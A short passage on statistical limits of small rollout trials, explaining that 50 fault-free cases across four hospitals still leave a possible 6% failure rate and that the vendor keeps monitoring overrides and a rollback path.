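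Small trials can easily miss rare faults. At 25 cases a month each, four hospitals would see about 50 cases in two weeks. Even if none of those cases went wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. The vendor therefore has to keep counting overrides after the last hospital has installed the fix. It also needs a way to restore the old version even if the new one has failed.
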